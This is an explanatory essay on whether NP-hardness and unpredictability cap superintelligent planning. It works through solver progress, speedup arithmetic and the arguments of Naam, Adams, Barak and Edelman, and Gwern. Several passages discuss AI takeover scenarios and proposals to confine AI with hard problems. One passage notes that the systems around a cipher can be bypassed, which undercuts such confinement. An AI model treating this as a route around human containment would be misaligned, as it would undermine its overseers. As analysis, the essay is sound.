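# What progress on hard combinatorial problems shows about superintelligent planning

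## Hard combinatorial problems and the question about superintelligence

A combinatorial optimization problem asks for the best choice among a finite but usually enormous set of options, such as the order in which a van visits its customers or the assignment of nurses to shifts. Most such problems that matter in practice are NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case and most experts believe none exists. Yet the programs that solve these problems have become thousands of times faster within a few decades.

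Writers cite that contrast in a debate about superintelligence, usually defined as an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning. Some take the progress of solvers as a sign that computational hardness would not hold such a system back. Others answer that hardness and the unpredictability of the world limit what any planner can gain, however intelligent. Both sides rely on the words "hard" and "faster", each of which has several meanings.

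### Three problems in miniature

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For four cities with distances AB 10, BC 12, CD 9, DA 14, AC 17 and BD 16, there are only three different round trips. A-B-C-D-A has length 45, A-B-D-C-A has length 52 and A-C-B-D-A has length 59, so the first is the shortest. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 round trips, which makes 181,440 for ten cities and about 61 quadrillion for twenty. Each list of cities is an *instance* of the problem. A *solver* is a program that takes any instance and searches for a solution.

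SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose a night shift needs Ann or Bo, Ann works only if Chen does, and Bo and Chen refuse to work together. This is the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Two of the eight possible rosters satisfy it: Ann with Chen, or Bo alone. If the shift also needs Ann or Chen but can't have both, no roster works, and a SAT solver has to establish that too.

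Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) means optimizing a linear objective under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a workshop earns a profit of 5 on each table and 4 on each bench. A table takes 6 hours and 1 board, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 boards, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards. If it could sell fractions of furniture, the best plan would be 3 tables and 1.5 benches, for a profit of 21. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 bench gives 19. The best whole-number plan is 4 tables and no benches, for a profit of 20, and rounding the fractional plan cannot produce it. (The problem would be "mixed" if it also had a variable that could be fractional, such as litres of varnish.) The fractional plan proves that no plan can earn more than 21. This shows, without further search, that the plan worth 20 is within 5 per cent of the best possible, a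 percentage called the *optimality gap*.

### Growth, P and NP

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size n of the instance. Growth is polynomial if the time stays below some fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives the example of finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, which takes at most on the order of n^3 steps, so doubling the network multiplies the work by eight. Under exponential growth such as 2^n, adding one item doubles the work. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, n^3 steps take a thousandth of a second and 2^n steps take about 40 trillion years.

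P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP, which includes P, is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as Konstantin Kakaes explains in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Strictly, both classes contain yes-or-no questions, so the TSP enters NP in the form "is there a round trip shorter than 50?", and the trip of length 45 shows that the answer is yes. The claim that *no* trip is shorter than 45 has no known kind of evidence that is always short enough to check quickly. Solvers often spend far longer proving that a tour is the best than finding it.

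A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. All three problems above are NP-hard, which theorists show by reduction, rewriting instances of one problem as instances of another. For example, the roster becomes a MILP if A, B and C are variables that equal 0 or 1 and the rules are written as A + B ≥ 1, C ≥ A and B + C ≤ 1. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. That task, the TSP, SAT and tens of thousands of other problems all reduce to each other, so either all of them have a fast method or none does.

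Whether P equals NP was still unsettled in early December 2026. Kakaes called it an open question on 3 December, and Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated the next day, discusses announced solutions only for the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which AI systems proved that year. The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. A month earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after AI models refuted a stronger hardness assumption. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised it to 96. According to Basu and Sabin, he wrote a day later that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow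 also believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

The date may not matter much for the argument about planners. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Worst case and average case

Good solvers can exist even if P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case. An algorithm's worst-case time at size n is the longest it takes on any instance of that size, so a single hard instance among billions can determine it, however quickly the algorithm solves the rest. For example, a TSP instance with a hundred cities spaced around a circle is easy because the shortest tour follows the circle. The roster is easy for a different reason. Each of its rules mentions only two people, and formulas of that form can be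 solved in polynomial time. If rules may mention three people, the problem becomes 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

Average-case hardness describes how hard a problem is on instances drawn from a specified probability distribution, such as cities placed uniformly at random in a square, or clauses picked at random. A problem may be easy on average under one distribution and hard under another, so any claim about average-case hardness must specify the distribution. Cryptographers need this kind of hardness because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys resist attack. A delivery firm's problems also come from some distribution, but nobody has specified it, or the distribution of problems a superintelligent planner would set itself.

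### Four meanings of "returns"

Suppose a courier firm replaces its routing software with a solver that is 1,000 times faster on the same hardware and instances. That factor is the *algorithmic speedup*. The firm's gain depends on what we count as a return to the better algorithm.

The simplest benefit of faster solving is time saved on a fixed instance. Suppose a delivery route that took 1,000 seconds to compute now takes one. If the old software already finished by midnight and the vans leave at seven in the morning, the speedup saves the firm only a little electricity.

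It may instead solve larger instances, for example by planning two depots together rather than separately. How much larger depends on how running time grows with instance size, and the answers differ so widely that each growth rate has to be calculated separately.

The firm can instead keep the same instance and deadline and use the new solver to find a better solution. Suppose that in ten minutes the old software found routes 3 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and the new solver finds routes only 1 per cent longer. The possible improvement is limited by the *headroom*, the distance between the best current performance and the best possible. The headroom was 3 per cent with the old software and is now 1 per cent, so no later solver, however fast, can shorten the routes by more than that.

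The firm's owners care about actual costs and punctuality. If driving makes up a fifth of costs, routes that are 2 per cent shorter cut total costs by 0.4 per cent, but only if the distances in the computer match the roads and the customers are at home. A route that looks better in the model can be worse in practice, for instance when the model leaves out the traffic around a school at half past eight.

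The return can be large in one of these senses and almost zero in the others. Benchmark histories mostly measure how long solvers take on fixed instances, but claims about superintelligence are nearly always about outcomes.

### From speedup to size

If running time grows as b^n, a solver that is s times faster can handle log s / log b more variables in the same time, whatever the starting size. If running time grows as n^k, the same speedup multiplies the number of variables it can handle by the k-th root of s. If the old solver could handle at most 100 variables, the new limits are as follows.

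| Running time grows as | Gain from a 1,000-fold speedup | New size | New size after a 1,000,000-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | about 10 more variables | 110 | 120 |
| 1.3^n | about 26 more variables | 126 | 153 |
| n^3 | 10 times as many variables | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A program that compares every possible sequence of actions can plan ten days further ahead after a 1,000-fold speedup if it has two actions to choose from each day, and three days further if it has ten. With the same speedup, a program whose running time grows as the cube of the number of days could plan ten times as far ahead.

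A better algorithm can also lower the base of the exponential. Lowering it from 2 to 1.3 multiplies the largest manageable size by log 2 / log 1.3, or about 2.64, so a limit of 100 variables rises to about 264. Gaining the same 164 variables with the base still at 2 would require a machine faster by a factor of 2^164, which is a fifty-digit number. Improvements in the base therefore help more than any plausible amount of hardware, although the running time still grows exponentially.

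A speedup measured at a single size does not show whether the algorithm takes fewer steps or just runs each step faster. On an instance with 16 variables, going from 2^n steps to 1.3^n saves a factor of nearly 1,000, about the same as running each of the original steps 1,000 times faster. But in a fixed amount of time, the faster steps add only about ten variables to the largest solvable instance, while the better algorithm multiplies its size by 2.64. Telling the two apart requires measuring at several sizes to see whether the speedup grows.

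The bases 2 and 1.3 are illustrations, and for SAT the underlying theory has recently changed. Until October 2026 most theorists accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If so, research could lower the base but never bring it arbitrarily close to 1. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed the strong form of this hypothesis among assumptions that nobody could be sure of but that were unlikely to be disproved soon. Ten years later models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved both forms. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary proof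 in 18 pages.

The base for 3-SAT therefore falls towards 1 as instances grow, but too slowly to matter at any size a computer can hold. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the best version of its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method inside modern SAT solvers. The best known algorithms for the TSP still take roughly 2^n steps, he notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), because rewriting a tour as a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables for the result to carry over. So one of the largest theoretical advances on SAT in decades yields, for now, no return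 in any of the four senses, and the everyday gains in solver speed were made without it.

The arithmetic supports either side of the argument about superintelligence, depending on how the difficulty of a planner's problems grows. If it grows like the 2^n row of the table, even enormous advances in software add only a few steps of foresight, and those who argue for a ceiling have a strong case. If it grows more like the n^3 row, because real problems have structure that a clever program can use, the worst case is a poor guide to what the planner could do. Speedups on benchmark instances do not show which is true, because people specified those instances in full beforehand and often chose them because solvers could nearly solve them. A planner in the world has to work out for itself what the problem is, and it benefits from a better answer only to the extent that humans have left room for improvement.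 The question is what solver progress would have to show to count as evidence about a superhuman planner.

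## The view that computational limits cap superhuman planning

Writers who believe superhuman planning has a ceiling give two reasons. Some argue that useful tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even a far better mind could solve only slightly larger cases than people can. Others argue that the world is so unpredictable beyond a certain horizon that extra skill stops helping, even for a planner with unlimited computing time. Faster solvers are evidence about the first reason but hardly bear on the second, because a solver is given the whole problem at the start.

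### Hardness as a limit on any mind

Nobody knows how a superintelligent system would think, so most predictions about what it could do are guesses. Complexity theory is attractive here because its results are about problems rather than particular ways of solving them. If a problem has no fast algorithm, no system running on anything like a known computer can solve every instance of it quickly.

Adams (2026) bases his case against fears of superintelligence on computational limits in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on the website of the venture firm Pebblebed. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory FAIR, complains that debates about superintelligence usually grant it godlike powers of computation and ask only whether it could seize a power grid or talk a student into mixing chemicals. In his view, no entity handles information with the agility these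 debates assume. Cryptographers already use computational limits to stop attackers by forcing them to solve a hard problem, and Adams would confine AI systems in the same way. He expects naturally occurring hard problems to confine them even if nobody sets out to, because, he argues, the intractability results apply however smart the systems are.

Ordinary planning is full of such problems. Choosing what to pack under an airline's weight limit is the knapsack problem, and timetabling exams so that no student has two at once is a form of graph colouring. Both are NP-hard. Planning under uncertainty is harder still, because a plan must include a response to each possible event. A planner with two possible actions a day faces 1,024 sequences over ten days. If any of three events may follow each action, it faces about 60 million histories over the same period. A 1,000-fold speedup then lets it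 plan less than four days further ahead, compared with about ten days further without the uncertain events. If the planner also sees only part of the situation, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is NP-hard to solve even over a limited number of steps.

The weak step in Adams's argument is the one from ciphers to timetables. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical instances are hard, but nobody chooses exam timetables that way, and their NP-hardness guarantees only that some of them are hard. Adams also describes the theoretical grounds for hardness as extremely robust. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, six months after his post, does little to weaken his conclusion, but it should lower anyone's confidence that experts know exactly what the computational limits are.

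### Naam's machine that designs machines

Computational hardness would matter most if it limited the design of AI itself. In early 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam published two guest posts on this on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He was answering Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in 1993 that the first smarter-than-human intelligence would create a smarter one in less time, and that this cycle would keep accelerating. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam replies that most real-world problems do not scale linearly.

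His example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't solve the exact equations for systems with more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and even the fastest and least accurate of these take time that grows as N^2, where N is the number of electrons. The argument doesn't depend on NP-hardness, because polynomial running times can also be impractically long. If a method's running time grows as N^4 and it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes almost two years for 1,000 electrons and about 19,000 years for 10,000.

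Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N^2 problem. In his original version, which Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That can't be right, since the AI could at least copy itself. Naam had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. In his updated text, the successor is 40 per cent more intelligent than the first AI, the next machine is 19 per cent more intelligent than the successor, and the series levels off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

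The corrected numbers assume that the effort a designer can put in is proportional to its intelligence, and that the effort needed to build a mind is proportional to the square of that mind's intelligence. If a human team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2, then a designer with intelligence I builds a successor with intelligence 2√I. This gives the sequence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. Each step multiplies intelligence by the square root of the previous step's factor. If the effort needed grows as the mind's intelligence to the power a, with a above 1, the limit is 2^(a/(a − 1)) times the team's intelligence.

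| Effort needed to build intelligence I grows as | Final level, with the human team at 1 |
|---|---|
| I | no limit |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 |
| I^1.5 | 8 |
| I^2 | 4 |
| I^3 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that in this model any exponent above 1 rules out an endless runaway. But the final level of ability depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured. Even the exponent he chose puts the ceiling well above the human level, with machines four times as able as the entire team that started the process.

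In the model, each designer also starts from nothing with a fixed time budget. If work instead accumulates, so that intelligence equals the square root of all effort so far, and effort is added at a rate equal to intelligence, then intelligence rises at a constant rate forever. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy contains a similar calculation. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches about T log T after time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. This is slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but it has no upper limit.

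In the second essay, Naam relies on a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence levels off for almost every non-linear difficulty. The curves leave out new hardware that becomes available over time. Naam's best real example, Intel, does not level off. He describes the company as a superhuman intelligence made of tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores, all devoted to designing better processors. He observes that the time per doubling stayed roughly constant, which means growth was exponential. This is good evidence against a near-instant takeoff, but it does little to support a low ceiling.

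Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, called both essays excellent but thought the question was more like the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations from a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough. Naam's exponent is similarly uncertain.

### Hard mathematics and human work

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, uses computational hardness to make a different argument, about jobs. In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace* (2018), he argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people will have work at the frontier with no end date in sight. He expects machines smarter than people one day, though not in the foreseeable future, so he only partly agrees with those who argue for a ceiling.

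Myhrvold's conclusion doesn't follow from hardness alone, because a problem that is intractable for computers is also intractable for people. Humans stay ahead only if they are better than machines at the work that is still feasible, and no theorem implies that they are. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes how, in 2026, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old algebra problem, by combining something like intuition with extensive search. The counterexample was hard to find among the many possibilities but quick to check. The limits Myhrvold invoked did not stop AI from doing some of the work he had reserved for people.

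*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* makes a more academic form of the argument, basing scepticism about AI in mathematics on two classic results. One is that no algorithm can decide every question of first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof. The other is that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Both results rule out a machine that settles everything, but not one that settles far more than mathematicians can.

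### The argument in numbered steps

Naam and Myhrvold leave out several steps between the mathematics and their conclusions about the future of AI. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who rejects the argument, filled in the missing steps in order to criticize them. The version below keeps Gwern's numbering and separates the mathematical claims from the empirical ones.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
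|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult. | Empirical. Proofs classify problems, but only observation shows which problems agents meet. |
| 2 | Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | Mathematical in part, and only for the hardest instances if P ≠ NP. Empirical for the rest. |
| 3 | The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger sizes than the others. | Mathematical once the growth rate and the agent's advantage are known. Both are empirical. |
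| 4 | Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward. | Empirical |
| 5 | Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. | Empirical |
| 6 | An AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences. | Follows from 1 to 5 |
| 7 | If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too. | Empirical |
| 8 | Superhuman AIs will have only small consequences in total. | Follows from 6 and 7 |

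Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows and considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

Step 3 is strongest when running time grows as 2^n. A planner a million times faster than its rivals can then handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, and few people would call that a different order of intelligence. But this calculation assumes that the better planner runs the same algorithm faster. An algorithm with a lower exponential base would multiply the number of variables it can handle rather than adding a fixed number, and P ≠ NP doesn't rule out finding one. Nor does P ≠ NP imply that running times are exponential, only that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

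The argument's mathematical support is easiest to overstate at step 2. No theorem specifies what "small" means, and worst-case hardness doesn't determine whether the limit for the instances people care about is 50 variables or 50 million. Records of past solver performance can help estimate that limit, at least for some kinds of problem.

Results in complexity theory don't support steps 4, 5 and 7, which concern the value of solutions, so someone can accept every such result and still reject the conclusion at any of these steps. For the courier firm, slightly shorter routes meant slightly lower costs. In an auction, however, a bidder with slightly lower costs may win the whole contract, and a firm that wins such contracts every year may end up owning its rivals. Step 7 also neglects the number of planners. A million copies of a competent planner could change an economy even if none of them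 solved a larger problem than a person can.

### The horizon beyond which skill stops paying

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept for the sake of argument that some future AI far outperforms all humans across many fields, but they deny that this would make it much better at long-term strategy. Their argument doesn't rely on NP-hardness.

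Barak and Edelman illustrate the reason with a schematic diagram, not a plot of data. It shows how predictable events are at different distances into the future, and how much skill, computing power or data a nearly optimal prediction takes. Events further out are more uncertain, and at first predicting them also takes more ability. But beyond some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple baseline, such as the historical average. The baseline takes only modest skill, so extra ability doesn't help there. They compare this with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to work on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" and skip those that a rule of thumb can answer and those that no one can predict.

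A chaotic system shows how the horizon arises. (Barak and Edelman use the word "chaotic" loosely, but they regard sensitivity to initial conditions as crucial.) Suppose a small error in measuring today's situation doubles every two days until it is as large as the normal variation in whatever the forecaster wants to predict. Measurements 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about forty days. The arithmetic is the same for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, where a computer 1,000 times faster can handle an n only about ten larger in the same time. But more accurate measurements require better instruments, and a planner can't get them by thinking harder about the data it has.

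The other half of the argument is about who the AI would compete with. Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can evaluate on their own merits, from long-term goals, whose success nobody can assess with confidence until the strategy is complete. Designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week's return are short-term in this sense, while maximizing a company's value over the next decade is long-term. They argue that AI could take control from humanity only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful in several key domains than any with only short-term goals. Otherwise people could match a long-term planner by using short-term AI for engineering, security and analysis.

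Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser can justify a proposal using a measure people understand. For example, it can justify selling at a loss by the market share the firm would gain. The AI chief executive might have a strategy more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be explained only by an exponentially large tree of moves and replies. The human-led firm would miss such strategies, but Barak and Edelman expect it to lose little, because real events would soon depart from the tree.

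They also point out that verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it, so even a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. This works for a bridge or a satisfying assignment, but less well for the queen sacrifice, because there may be no short proof that a strategy succeeds against every reply. If such strategies did work in the real world, the human firm would have trouble checking them.

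They also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to the rewards it receives, and a system may rarely reach a reward that comes only after many steps. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the reward, but fewer than 1 per cent of hundred-step attempts do. This is an obstacle to building a long-term planner, which is a separate question from what one could achieve. Better training methods could remove the obstacle without making the world any more predictable.

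One reader objected in a comment on the essay that an AI needs only one working strategy beyond human comprehension, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy works. This is a fair objection to the title, but the essay claims only that such strategies have diminishing returns. Another difficulty is that a planner can gain over the long term without seeing far ahead. A courier firm that replans every morning and does slightly better than its rivals each day may dominate the city in ten years without a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman would answer that the rivals have good short-term AI too. Their argument therefore depends both on unpredictability making long-range cleverness less valuable and on shared tools cancelling the short-range advantage.

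### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman use data on people as evidence that intelligence helps less with long-range decisions. They reproduce average cognitive scores from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish army entrance tests of men who later entered various elite occupations. The average for all men is 5, with a standard deviation of 2. They think politicians and chief executives need to plan over longer horizons than people in the other occupations.

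| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
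| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the average, and they don't. Doctors score higher on these tests than the heads of large firms but earn a third as much.

The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. Three standard deviations above the average would be 11 on the Swedish army's scale, which stops at 9, so no occupation could have averaged that high. The averages also reflect how people get into a job. Medical schools select applicants by grades, which correlate with such scores, while a man may run a firm of fifteen people because he founded it or his father did. Finding out whether intelligence helps in the job itself would require comparing the results of firms whose chief executives differ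 in score but are otherwise alike. Barak and Edelman think it implausible that firms simply choose chief executives badly, given how well they pay them.

But among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, and pay nearly triples. Barak and Edelman define long-range decisions partly by the number of people involved, so by their definition the higher scorers hold the longest-range jobs in business. This doesn't prove that intelligence causes success, but it makes the table weak evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence, especially for an AI whose advantage over people might be many times the gap between a doctor and a mayor.

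The division of jobs is also debatable. Another commenter objected that scientists pursue long-term programmes too, citing Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If scientists count as long-range planners, high scores accompany long planning horizons more often than the table suggests.

### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

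Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform humans as chess did. Their two main examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at these than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, because much of the remaining error is irreducible. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion, and remark that being much smarter than a dog doesn't help much in getting a bone away from it.

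This view is about how much room for improvement remains, and it can be true of one task and false of another. For a delivery route, a solver can often prove a limit on how much better the route could be. Nobody has a comparable limit for election forecasts. When the best human forecasters stop improving, they may have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or only of what people can do with the data and time they have, and we can't tell which from their scores alone.

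## The view that better algorithms get past hardness in practice

Writers who doubt that hardness would hold back a superintelligence usually start with the success of existing programs on hard problems. Their favourite example is SAT, the first problem proved NP-complete. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle open questions.

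*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for the solver researchers. It dates the breakthrough to around 2000, when solvers began to learn from dead ends by adding a new rule after each contradiction. Solvers could soon handle circuit-checking problems with tens of thousands of variables. They later settled a puzzle about Pythagorean triples, which asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Solvers showed that this is already impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2^7825 ways to colour those numbers. The proof fills about 200 terabytes, but a computer can check it.

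Fichte and colleagues credit algorithms more than hardware for such results. They make no claim about superintelligence, and they warn that solvers "are not NP oracles", the imaginary devices in complexity theory that answer any NP question at once. A real solver may not finish in a reasonable time and does badly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

Gwern draws the larger conclusion in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to algorithms that are always right, find the exact optimum and cope with every possible instance. An agent in the world can drop any of these requirements, or avoid the problem altogether. (Gwern also allows that the theory itself may change, as it did in October 2026 for the exponential time hypothesis, though without any practical gain so far.)

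### Ways around a hard problem

An algorithm can drop the requirement of certainty. To check whether a 300-digit number is prime, the Miller–Rabin test does a short calculation with a randomly chosen number and repeats it. A number that isn't prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes forty rounds less than once in 10^24 attempts. Gwern observes that after enough rounds, a cosmic ray is more likely to cause a computer error than the algorithm is to be wrong. But most theorists believe that any problem that can be solved in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it, and they have known how to do this for primality testing since 2002. So randomness probably doesn't defeat NP-hardness, but it does help in practice. In the 1990s, solvers that made random local changes to a trial solution did well on planning problems,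 although they could never prove that no plan existed.

Good average behaviour matters more than a good worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, makes about 28 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order and about 500 billion in its worst case, and programmers use it anyway. Gwern argues that SAT and the TSP are similar, and cites work by Jussi Rintanen, who in 2012 translated benchmark planning problems into SAT. One problem, about satellites, had nearly a million possible actions and became a formula with about 20 million variables. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without having to undo a choice. This is impressive, but it means the instance was easy despite its size, so solving it didn't overcome any hardness.

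An opponent can also choose the instances. Anyone who knows how a simple version of quicksort works can send it lists that trigger the worst case. The program can easily prevent this by making some of its choices at random, so that no particular list is reliably bad. There is no comparable trick for breaking a good cipher. A planner with intelligent rivals may likewise face problems that they picked for their difficulty.

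A specialized algorithm uses what the planner knows about its instances. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, though, a program can go through the list once and count how many times each mark occurs. The lower bound doesn't apply to this program because it doesn't compare marks with each other. But somebody has to notice a useful fact like this range of marks, and a superintelligence is supposed to cope with problems that nobody has studied. Some of this work is already automated. Fichte and colleagues describe programs that predict which solver will do best on an instance, or adjust a solver's settings to suit a collection of benchmarks. These programs need similar problems to learn from, which a courier firm has but a government facing a new kind of crisis may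 not have.

A planner can also accept an answer slightly worse than the best, such as a tour of 1.9 million cities that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. For some problems, however, even rough answers are hard to guarantee. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved this for the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid in many dimensions nearest to a given target. On standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a point within a certain multiple of the smallest distance, and that multiple grows as a power of the number of dimensions. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the complexity theorist Yuen (2026) was struck that the proof needs nothing like the unique games conjecture, an assumption behind many earlier results of this kind.

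An AI that is better at mathematics will therefore find new limits as well as new methods. The limits found by AI so far leave plenty of room for better algorithms. The closest-vector theorem is about worst cases. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was most excited by another result from the same batch, a minimum number of arithmetic steps for computing the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. For a table with n rows, the minimum grows as n² log log n, barely more than the n² entries in the table, while the best known methods take about 2^n steps. The gap between what theorists can rule out and what programs can do is enormous, and neither side of the debate can count it as evidence.

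Changing the problem relies less on mathematics than the other ways around hardness. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but its owner can stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. Gwern also points to Edward Snowden's leaks, which showed that the US National Security Agency got round strong ciphers by intercepting computers in the post and planting bugs in them, or by obtaining the keys. This example counts against Adams's proposal to confine AI with hard problems, because the systems around a cipher can fail even if the cipher holds. In other cases a machine may do something people would never attempt, such as working out from the image alone where any photograph was taken.

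Gwern connects this with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A planner needn't foresee events it can control, so control would be a good answer to Barak and Edelman's horizon where it is possible. Von Neumann was lecturing about the weather around 1950, and meteorologists have since become very good at forecasting it but still can't control it. Voters, competitors and storms are harder to control than the layout of a warehouse floor, although a planner can sometimes remove a particular uncertainty. For example, a courier that delivers to lockers no longer has to predict who will be at home.

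The remaining option is more hardware. Gwern objects that Naam assumes each machine has a fixed amount of computation, whereas a capable AI could acquire more, as large technology companies have done with their millions of processor cores. But extra computation helps little where running time grows exponentially, and not every solver can use the extra machines. According to Fichte and colleagues, SAT solving has not yet benefited from massive parallelism, partly because solvers working on different parts of a formula have to share the rules they learn. Massive parallelism did work for the Pythagorean triples problem, which researchers split into about a million pieces, giving each one to an ordinary solver.

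### Constant factors and small advantages

Complexity theory deliberately ignores how long each step takes, so two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better code or specialized chips. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who tested four ways of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Knuth expected a sophisticated method to be the fastest because it examined much of the data only half as often, but it took two to three times as long as a much older method.

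This shows that growth rates alone don't decide which program is faster at a given size. Gwern also suggests that constant factors would let the better agent solve problems several times larger. That holds for polynomial running times but not for exponential ones, so the reply works only where something else, such as structure in the instances, has already slowed the growth. In one of Gwern's examples, constant factors count against the machine with the better growth rate. Quantum computers should have a much better growth rate than ordinary ones for simulating molecules, but each of their operations is far slower.

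The argument about rewards is stronger. Gwern argues that slightly better solutions can bring much greater rewards, and mentions shipping companies, whose profits are a few per cent of revenue. If the courier firm's profit is 3 per cent of revenue, saving even 0.4 per cent of its costs raises profit by about 13 per cent.

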